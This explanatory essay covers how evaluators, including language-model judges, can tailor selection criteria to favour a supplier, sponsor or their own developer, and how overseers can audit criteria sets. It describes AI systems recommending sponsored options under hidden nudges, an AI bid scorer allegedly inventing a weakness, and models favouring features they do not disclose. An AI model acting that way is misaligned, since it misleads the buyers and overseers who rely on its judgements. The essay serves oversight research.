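The OECD (2025), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, advises on preventing this in its guidelines on bid rigging. It tells authorities to have someone independent check the specifications before publication, check consultants for links with bidders, and keep records of what firms said during market research, partly so that someone can later look for bias in the specifications. It also recommends describing the result the buyer wants instead of a brand or a way of achieving it. A company that asks for "no unauthorised access to customer data" leaves suppliers more ways to qualify than one that asks for B's encryption product.

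Prior knowledge is harder to control when a language model writes the criteria. An organisation can keep the bids out of the model's instructions, but the model may have learned about well-known suppliers in training. If it associates good cloud storage with the market leader, it could write criteria that describe the leader's product before any bids arrive. The same concern applies when a model writes a rubric for answers that it or a closely related model will produce, since it may be able to predict them.

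### AI tools that evaluate bids

No European court or authority appears to have ruled on how Article 67 applies when an AI system scores bids. The existing cases all concern human committees, but they suggest that it matters whether the model writes criteria or only applies them. If a contracting authority let a model write sub-criteria after opening the bids, a losing bidder could rely on *Lianakis*. If the authority fixed the criteria and weights itself and used the model only for scoring, the model and its instructions would be more like the scale in *TNS Dimarso*. The authority might not have to publish them, but it would normally have to settle them before opening the bids.

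The Latvian agency that supervises foreign-funded projects has tested AI on a different task, checking whether procurement procedures were in order. Its director told ECM Connection (2026) that the system could handle about 70 percent of the review questions for one procedure at the first stage. People still make the decisions, and the tool doesn't choose between bids.

*Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (Federal News Network, 2026) reports that no U.S. federal acquisition rule governs how agencies use AI to evaluate bids. Some losing bidders have challenged this use of AI. *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award* (Washington Technology, 2026) describes a lawsuit by Trax, which lost a contract for services at a missile range. Trax alleges that an AI tool invented a weakness in its bid and that nobody on the evaluation board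 checked. The Army has conceded that the record does not support one of the weaknesses it found, but the records don't show whether people or software assigned the winner's strengths.

That dispute is about false scores, not criteria chosen to suit a bid. It still matters for committing to criteria in advance, because nobody can check that an evaluator kept to its criteria without a record of what it did. Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?* (2026) cites one invitation to bid that mentions an AI tool and states, "Any generated report data is not saved." The law firm asks how a losing bidder could test such a tool. It suggests that another contractor, Salient CRGT, abandoned a complaint about AI evaluation because it lacked information. The GAO, the federal office that hears such protests, lists the protest as denied in its docket entry, *Salient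 CRGT, Inc* (2026).

Ward Hadaway, a British law firm, advises authorities to disclose in the procurement documents any use of AI, keep detailed records of how the tool works, and leave critical judgements to qualified people. An authority that followed this advice would give bidders some of what they need to check a commitment to fixed criteria, if the records included the exact criteria the model applied.

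### Writing the evidence down first

Two experiments on language models come close to testing commitment to criteria in advance. In the first, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (*Faithful or Fabricated?*, 2026) tried to stop judges from adjusting their reasons to fit a label. The judges were five small open-weight models, which compared pairs of summaries. In most of the tests, one language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was better. The researchers then labelled one as written by a language model and the other as written by an older summarising program.

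The judges worked in three ways. Some gave a verdict directly, with a short explanation. Some used structured reasoning, in which the instructions told them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. The third method, *Proof-Before-Preference*, has three steps:

1. The judge writes notes on each criterion, quoting the passages that support them, and gives no verdict.
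2. The notes are locked, and the judge scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only the notes.
3. The judge adds up the scores with equal weights and justifies the result from the same notes.

In one test, the judges first saw false labels and then learned the true ones. In two others, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text or rewrote it in a more confident tone. The table shows the range across the five judges.

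| | Direct verdict | Structured reasoning | Proof-Before-Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts revised after seeing the true labels | 76–85% | 76–82% | 5–22% |
| Shift towards the padded summary, in points | 4–11 | 9–14 | 0–2 |
| Shift towards the more confident summary, in points | 4–11 | 8–14 | 0–2 |

Structured reasoning barely helped with labels, and it made the judges more susceptible to padding and confidence. Tapwal and colleagues suggest that a confident tone earns extra credit on criteria such as fluency. If so, a judge can use a criterion to justify a preference it already has, and a fixed list of criteria may do little good unless the judge also has to show its evidence on each one.

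The paper describes structured reasoning as producing a score for every criterion, but the prompt it prints asks only for a verdict and a few sentences of explanation. Proof-Before-Preference therefore differed from structured reasoning in requiring scores and arithmetic as well as locked notes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of locking. Part of the method's success also follows from its design, since a label that changes after the judge has locked its notes can hardly affect a total based on them. Even with this method, when the true labels were visible from the start, as much as 77 percent of the movement in one judge's verdicts went towards the option the label favoured.

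The more important limit for steering is that the researchers chose the four criteria and used the same ones in both structured methods. The experiment tested whether judges should commit to their evidence before choosing a winner, not whether they should commit to their criteria before seeing the options. To test the latter, researchers would have to let judges write their own criteria, some before and some after seeing the labelled summaries. The five judges had only 7 to 9 billion parameters each, and the paper gives no confidence intervals, so the exact figures may not carry over to stronger models.

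### Asking for a table first

The second experiment involved an assistant with a reason to favour one option. Wu and colleagues (2026) had found that most of 23 models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative when the booking site's instructions gently encouraged it. Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the study with ten open-weight models and two from OpenAI. Each model saw two flights to Mumbai with similar schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700. The ten open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9 percent of 1,000 trials.

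The researchers then added one of four short requests to the user's message. The table shows how often the models still recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the user added | Ten open-weight models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
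| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The baseline is uncertain because another language model had to classify the replies. GPT-4o classified 47 percent of them as recommending the sponsored flight, while GPT-4o-mini classified 71 percent of the same replies that way. The effect of the table is much more certain, since the rate with the table stayed below 2 percent whichever model did the classifying.

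The request for a table also specified which criterion the model should use, so this result doesn't prove that laying out the facts first prevents steering. Naming the criterion without a table worked almost as well, and Maier and colleagues didn't test a table on its own. The table may have helped GPT-4o, which still chose the sponsored flight in 13 of 100 trials when given only the criterion and in none when also asked for a table.

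The model also didn't commit to anything before it saw the options, because the flights, the sponsorship and the user's criterion all reached it together. And when two flights have similar schedules, "the cheapest acceptable one" leaves almost nothing to judge. The result better supports the narrower claim that an evaluator has less room to favour a sponsor when someone else names a precise criterion. A general appeal had much less effect. When the researchers changed the site's own instructions to tell GPT-4o to serve only the customer, it still recommended the sponsored flight 26 percent of the time, down from 45 percent.

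A neutral table would help less in choosing among the three suppliers. It would show that A is cheaper and B is more secure, but not whether price or security matters more. An evaluator could also omit support and track record.

### The price of committing early

The most serious drawback of fixing the criteria early is that an important one may be forgotten. If the company had committed to its original six, it would have had to ignore A's fee for exporting data, which it discovered only by reading the contracts. To reduce this risk, the company could score bids from an earlier purchase, notice what the criteria miss, and correct the list before the new bids arrive. A developer can likewise revise a rubric on one batch of answers and then freeze it for the next. This reveals many of the criteria that people would otherwise discover only while grading, though it can't reveal a problem that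 first appears in the new bids.

A fixed method can also turn out to be unusable. For example, a formula that divides the lowest price by each bidder's price fails if somebody bids zero. TenderWolf summarises a Belgian case in which Actiris, the Brussels employment agency, had announced a price-scoring method that was mathematically impossible to apply. Actiris substituted another method, which gave two different prices the same score, and the Council of State annulled the award. The impossibility did not excuse Actiris from following the law. Testing the formula on extreme bids beforehand would have been much less trouble than having the award annulled.

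Publishing the criteria also has drawbacks. The OECD advises authorities to be careful about how much detail they give on how the winner is chosen, because bidders can use it to collude. A model that knows the rubric may learn to satisfy its wording without giving better answers. Sealing the criteria until after the decision avoids both problems, but bidders then can't object to a tailored requirement in time.

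The company could keep some flexibility by reserving a small weight for matters that nobody foresaw. Suppose it reserves 5 percent and splits the rest equally among the original six criteria. B can then overtake A only if it leads by more than 6.3 points on the unforeseen criterion, so an evaluator would need an extreme score to steer the verdict. But B's 4-point lead on ease of leaving, where it scores 9 and A scores 5, would also be too small to change the result. The reserve would have to exceed 7.7 percent of the total weight before the export fee could make A lose the contract. If the fee matters more than a 5 percent reserve allows, the company has to change its criteria openly and invite new bids.

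## How an overseer can audit a criteria set

An evaluator can commit to a skewed list of criteria before it sees the bids, and a verdict based on a skewed list can pass every robustness check. To find out whether the list itself is sound, an overseer has to examine the criteria and where they came from.

An audit can combine four checks. The table separates what researchers have established about each one from what is only a proposal.

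| Check | What it can reveal | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the list with textbook standards | Gaps, overlaps and vague criteria | The standards are widely taught, but they describe good analysis, not honest analysis |
| Have others derive the criteria independently | Criteria the evaluator left out or added | Experiments show that people forget many of their own objectives and that pooled lists are fuller. Whether comparing lists exposes steering is untested |
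| Swap the labels on the options | Criteria that depend on which option has the favoured label | Researchers have used swaps on verdicts and yes-or-no decisions. Using them on lists of criteria is a proposal |
| Look for a pattern across decisions | Repeated choices that help the same kind of option | A proposal, illustrated below with invented figures |

### Standards for a good list

Keeney and Raiffa's textbook *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976) lists five properties that a set of criteria should have. The set should be complete, covering everything important to the decision, and operational, so that people can use it. It should be decomposable, so that someone can judge one part without first settling the others. It should also be non-redundant, counting nothing twice, and minimal, with no more criteria than the decision needs. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues compared several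 textbooks in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies* and found much the same standards under different names.

The French tradition of decision analysis has a stricter version. Roy, in *Coherent Criterion Family and Decision Aiding in the Description Problematic*, calls a family of criteria coherent if it meets three logical requirements:

- It is exhaustive: if two options score the same on every criterion, nobody has a reason left to prefer one of them.
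- It is cohesive: if two options are equally good and one then improves on a single criterion, that option must be at least as good as the other overall.
- It is non-redundant: removing any criterion would break one of the other two requirements.

Roy and Bouyssou, in *Decision-aid*, add that the people involved must understand the criteria and accept them as the basis of their work.

To test whether a criteria set is exhaustive, an overseer can imagine two bids that score the same on price, delivery time, security and ease of use, but score 9 and 3 on support. If the company would care which bid it got, its short list of four criteria is not exhaustive. The overseer can use the same test to check whether an added criterion belongs. If two bids match on all six original criteria and only one comes from a local firm, a company that buys its software online may not care which it gets. In that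 case, local presence doesn't belong on the list.

Each criterion also needs a sound measure. Keeney and Gregory say in *Selecting Attributes to Measure the Achievement of Objectives* (2005) that measures should be unambiguous, comprehensive, direct, operational and understandable. A count of security certificates, for example, is not a direct measure of security.

Language models can do some of this checking. In *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026), three models vote on whether each criterion in a rubric measures a single behaviour, is free of contradictions, can be judged from the answer and its context, describes high and low scores concretely, and has a clear scope. The rubrics that did best on these checks were not the hardest to fool with answers written to exploit them. Each check also applies to one criterion at a time, so a rubric could pass all five with half the important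 criteria missing.

The standards can even help an evaluator hide steering, because completeness and brevity conflict. The evaluator can drop a criterion that hurts its preferred verdict and say the list should be short, or add one that helps and say the list should be complete. Marttunen and colleagues note that stakeholders like to include objectives that favour their preferred option, and that analysts may keep such objectives to satisfy them.

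Statistical methods for shortening a list of criteria need particular care. One method the paper examines is to look for criteria whose scores are correlated, since these may overlap. Each of the three suppliers has the same score on price as on track record, so an analyst might drop track record as redundant, which would give the contract to B. But the two criteria mean different things, and with only three bids the correlation could easily be a coincidence. The paper recommends the method mainly for cases with many options and many objectives. An overseer should ask whether two criteria would still overlap if other suppliers had bid.

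### What people and models forget

Honest people leave out many relevant criteria. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, asked business students to write down every objective that mattered to them in choosing a degree programme or a summer internship. The students then saw a master list of about 30 objectives, ticked those relevant to them, and matched these with the ones they had written.

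| Decision | Students | Relevant objectives | Listed unaided | Recognised only on the master list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-time degree | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| Executive degree | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

The forgotten objectives mattered to the students. When the executive students ranked their objectives a week later, 35 percent ranked first an objective they had failed to list. The internship students, who were facing a real choice and had a week to think about it, rated their forgotten objectives 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed.

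People given a master list might tick anything that sounds sensible. To check that the internship students were paying attention, the researchers added an objective nobody had mentioned, mentoring other employees. It got an average rating of only 2.9.

The paper also describes a real case from the 1990s, in which Keeney interviewed 12 executives about the objectives of a new software company that the disc-drive maker Seagate was forming. Each interview lasted about an hour and included prompts about customers, shareholders and staff, and the executives could revise their lists afterwards. Together they named 39 objectives, and the managers agreed that the pooled list described what the company wanted. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36 percent.

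Bond and colleagues expect such gaps to make decisions worse, but they did not test this. For an auditor, a missing criterion is weak evidence of steering. Forgetfulness could easily explain why a list omits support, but it is a poor explanation if the missing criteria are repeatedly the ones that would have hurt the same supplier.

Models also unintentionally omit criteria, as their low recall on RubricBench suggests. In *CritLens*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied purchases that people research by reading online reviews. In their system, a language model drafts criteria, software assigns short passages from the reviews to those criteria, and the user can see which passages fit none of them. In their case studies, the first draft covered less than 60 percent of the passages.

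According to the researchers, common topics crowd out rare ones. A buyer may not realise that compatibility matters until reading that a printer's driver stopped working after a Mac update. A procurement executive the researchers interviewed had tried ChatGPT for this kind of analysis and complained that it produced generic points about price and quality, without the details that mattered.

However, the model may have missed much more or much less than 40 percent of a buyer's objectives, because many reviews contain remarks that deserve no criterion and a single passage can reveal a decisive one. The leftover passages are still a good place to look for missing criteria. The company could similarly check its criteria against its staff's complaints about the last supplier.

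### Deriving the criteria again

To check an evaluator's list of criteria, the overseer can tell several people or models the purpose of the purchase and have each write criteria alone, without seeing the bids or the evaluator's list.

Hiding the evaluator's list matters because examples can narrow people's thinking. In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010), students who first saw four sample objectives later missed 10.8 relevant ones on average, compared with 7.9 for students who saw none. People who were simply asked to review their lists added an average of 0.55 objectives. Those who were told that most people miss more than half, and were asked for at least nine more, added 4.87, and these were about as important as the original ones. The paper recommends that members of a group try to double their own lists before discussing them.

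The Seagate counts give some idea of how many people to ask. Ten of the 39 objectives each came from only one or two of the twelve executives. Three executives picked at random would have named 28 of the 39 between them on average, and six would have named 35. These figures are optimistic, since the 39 don't include anything that all twelve forgot.

Two independent lists also allow a rough estimate of what both have missed, by a method that ecologists use to count fish. If the lists contain n₁ and n₂ criteria and have m in common, the estimated total is

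N = n₁n₂/m

If two lists of 8 and 9 criteria have 6 in common, the estimated total is 12 (8 × 9 ÷ 6). Together the lists contain 11 different criteria, so one is probably still missing. At Seagate, two executives' lists had 5.6 objectives in common on average, which gives an estimate of about 35, lower than the 39 that the twelve executives named. The estimate is too low when everyone thinks of the same obvious objectives and overlooks the same obscure ones.

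Language models may make this problem worse, because models trained on similar text may omit similar criteria. Suppose each of five models has a 50 percent chance of omitting a certain criterion. If their omissions are independent, all five will omit it about 3 percent of the time. But if a shared blind spot makes them all omit it 30 percent of the time, adding more models with the same blind spot can't bring that figure below 30 percent.

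The evidence on whether models omit the same criteria is indirect. On RubricBench, having a model write up to 32 rubrics for the same instruction hardly helped, which suggests that one model keeps missing the same criteria. Roy and colleagues warn that several judges can agree on a flawed reading of a rubric. Neither study measured how often models from different developers omit the same criterion. Until someone does, agreement among five models should count for less than agreement among a model, the staff who will use the product, and old complaints.

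Whoever writes the statement of purpose can also influence the verdict. If the stated purpose is "a secure system that staff find easy to use", every independent list will start with B's two strengths. The statement should describe the job to be done, and someone other than the evaluator should write it.

Once the lists are in, the overseer should score the bids on every criterion the evaluator left out and see which omissions would change the winner. The overseer should test the omitted criteria in combination as well as one at a time.

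| Criteria restored | A | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25 | 29 | B |
| Price | 33 | 34 | B |
| Track record | 33 | 34 | B |
| Price and track record | 41 | 39 | A |

Neither omission looks decisive alone, but together they change the winner from A to B. The overseer should therefore test omissions in combination, and try removing any criterion that appears only on the evaluator's list.

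The evaluator must then give a reason for each omission that helps to change the winner. A useful reason is one that somebody can check and that would apply whichever supplier it helped. For example, "Our own technicians handle support" is useful because the overseer can ask the technicians. "Support is less relevant here" is not enough unless the evaluator can say what makes this purchase different. Requiring reasons only for omissions that affect the winner keeps the work manageable, since independent lists will always differ in many harmless ways.

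### Swapping the labels on the options

Even when a reason sounds convincing, the evaluator might have dropped it if it had helped the other supplier. The label-swap test checks for this directly.

An overseer who suspects that the evaluator favours the company's present supplier can prepare two versions of the same file, one with the words "present supplier" on B's bid and the other with them on A's. The evaluator then writes a set of criteria from each version. If it leaves out support and track record when B has the label but includes them when A does, the labelled bid wins by 2 points both times.

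The overseer should calculate these results from scores that someone else fixed in advance, so that the label can't affect them. It should also compare the weights, any pass marks, and how the evaluator divided the criteria.

Language models often write slightly different criteria each time, so one pair of runs shows little. Suppose the overseer runs 100 pairs, shuffling the order of the bids, and the winner changes with the label in 22 of them. In 18 of the 22, the labelled bid wins both times, and in the other 4 it loses both times. If the label made no difference, the changes would be equally likely to go either way, and McNemar's test gives about a 1 in 230 chance of a split at least this uneven.

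Repeated runs are much easier with models than with people. A manager who has seen the first version will remember it, so researchers who study people have to compare groups, as in the hiring experiments. With a model, each run can use a fresh copy that has no memory of the earlier runs. But a hundred runs on one purchase show only how the model behaves on that purchase.

The test works best with a label that shouldn't matter. A supplier's name can indicate its track record, so an evaluator may be right to react to it. To control for this, the overseer can state the relevant record in each bid and swap invented names. A preference that depends on the content is harder to detect. A model that favours its own answers may recognise them by their style, in which case swapping the names would change nothing. To test for that, an overseer would have to rewrite each answer in the other's style without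 changing its substance.

### Searching for influences that nobody suspected

The overseer also has to guess which label to swap. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the guessing. Their method looks for features of the input that change a model's yes-or-no decisions although the model rarely gives them as a reason. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads about 30 sample cases and suggests features that might influence the decision. It doesn't see the tested model's answers.
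2. For each feature, it edits the cases into pairs, with one version that strengthens the feature and one that weakens or removes it. Another model discards features whose edits change other things too.
3. The tested model decides both versions, and McNemar's test checks whether the changed decisions go mostly in one direction.
4. A model reads the reasons given in the pairs where the decision changed. If more than 30 percent cite the feature as a justification, the method drops it, because the influence isn't hidden.

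Testing many features makes false alarms likely, so the method divides the usual 5 percent significance threshold by the number of features it tests. It also stops testing a feature early if the evidence is already strong or is unlikely to become strong, which cuts the cost by about a third.

The researchers tried this method on seven models, with 1,336 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications. The method detected influences that earlier researchers had identified by hand, such as gender and race, and others they hadn't looked for, such as fluency in Spanish and formal writing. In hiring, every reported gender effect favoured women and every reported racial effect favoured Black applicants, by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points.

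One example comes close to a shift in criteria because the same facts appeared to carry different weight in different decisions. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants from minority religions 3.7 points more often than otherwise identical applicants, and it mentioned religion in only 12.4 percent of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of applications with the same finances, it treated the applicant's debts as insurmountable in the first version but as outweighed by creditworthiness in the second.

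These effects are small, and for about a third of the reported biases the 95 percent confidence interval included zero. The models are also no longer the newest. The procedure, which needs no access to a model's internals, is the more lasting contribution.

To adapt it to criteria, an overseer could have the first model suggest features a bid might have, such as having a long proposal, or coming from the present supplier or the evaluator's own developer. The model would add each feature to one bid and then to the other. The evaluator would write a set of criteria for each version, and the overseer would apply each set to fixed scores and record which bid came first. McNemar's test would then show whether the criteria tended to favour the bid with the feature.

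Recording only the winner keeps the number of tests down. With 40 features, the threshold becomes 0.05/40, or 0.00125. The split of 18 to 4 has a probability of about 0.0043, so it would no longer count as significant, and the overseer would need more runs. Checking six criteria separately for each feature would mean 240 tests and a threshold six times as strict.

The adapted version should also keep the features that the evaluator mentions. Arcuschin and colleagues looked for hidden influences, but criteria that follow the favoured supplier are steered even if the evaluator says so. Its explanation can help the overseer decide whether the influence is legitimate. Nobody has shown that this adaptation works. It could fail in ways that a yes-or-no decision doesn't reveal, for instance if most changes to a list are too small to affect the winner.

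### Patterns across decisions

An overseer can't always rerun the evaluator, especially if it is a committee or a model the company no longer has, but past decisions may still show a pattern.

An overseer cannot prove steering from a single decision. Of the 15 four-criterion sets, 5 favour B, each by at least 2 points, as the company's short list does. An evaluator that picked four criteria at random would therefore favour B by at least 2 points a third of the time.

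Now suppose the overseer collects 20 purchases and works out the same share for each one. It counts the sets of the same size that favour the suspected favourite at least as much as the set actually used, and divides by the number of possible sets. If the share is a third or less, the set used falls in the favourite's top third. Without steering, the probability that at least 15 of the 20 do so is at most

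Σₖ C(20, k)(1/3)ᵏ(2/3)²⁰⁻ᵏ, for k from 15 to 20

which is about 0.00017, or once in 6,000.

This example uses invented figures and rests on strong assumptions, including that the 20 purchasing decisions are independent. If the company used one rubric for all of them, it chose its criteria only once, and the other 19 decisions add little evidence about how it chose.

The calculation also assumes that, without steering, every set of the same size is equally likely. Real buyers don't choose that way, and few would leave out price. Among the ten sets of four criteria that include price, only two favour B by at least 2 points, so the share for the short list falls from a third to a fifth. Genuine priorities can also produce the whole pattern. A hospital that always cares most about security will keep choosing criteria that help secure suppliers, so all 20 decisions may look suspicious if the suspected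 favourite is usually the most secure. The overseer should look for purchases where the favourite was weak on security. If the hospital still included security in its criteria, its priorities are the better explanation.

Naming the favourite before looking at the verdicts is equally important. The overseer can't treat the winner of each contract as the favourite, because the winner under any set tends to be an option that the set suits. In the suppliers example, 10 of the 15 sets fall in the top third for the supplier that wins under them. If all 20 purchases were similar, an evaluator choosing sets at random would have about a 30 percent chance of picking one from the winner's top third for at least 15 purchases. The overseer therefore has to identify the favourite from information outside the results, for example that an option is the present supplier, a sponsor or a product of the evaluator's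 own developer.

An overseer who watches many evaluators should be cautious about weaker patterns, because some will arise by chance. Under the same assumptions, an evaluator that doesn't steer has about a 4 percent chance of reaching 11 out of 20, so about four of every 100 honest evaluators would reach it. The overseer can use such a result to choose which evaluators to give a label-swap test.

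### The objection that no list is neutral

There is no correct list of criteria, and a critic may object that all this presupposes one. Roy argues, for theoretical and practical reasons, that no set rules can derive a family of criteria automatically from the consequences of the options. Marttunen and colleagues likewise say that a decision usually has many potentially good representations.

An overseer can test whether a list of criteria depends on which option the evaluator favours without knowing which list is best. The hospital and the stationery shop have different priorities, but both could pass a label-swap test.

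The objection has some force against the other checks. They require someone to decide which omissions matter, what counts as a good reason and which sets an honest evaluator might have used, and those decisions involve values. The overseer should therefore report these judgments separately from the evidence of dependence. It might tell the company's board that the criteria did not change when the labels did, but that the list leaves out support, and including it would narrow B's lead to a single point. The board should decide whether support matters because it answers for the purchase. For a rubric used to train a model, the developer has that responsibility.

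An evaluator can pass the label-swap test with bad criteria. A model that always rewards confidence over accuracy will apply the same poor standard to every answer, whoever wrote it. Independently written lists of criteria may reveal that accuracy is missing, but someone with authority over the rubric still has to add it.
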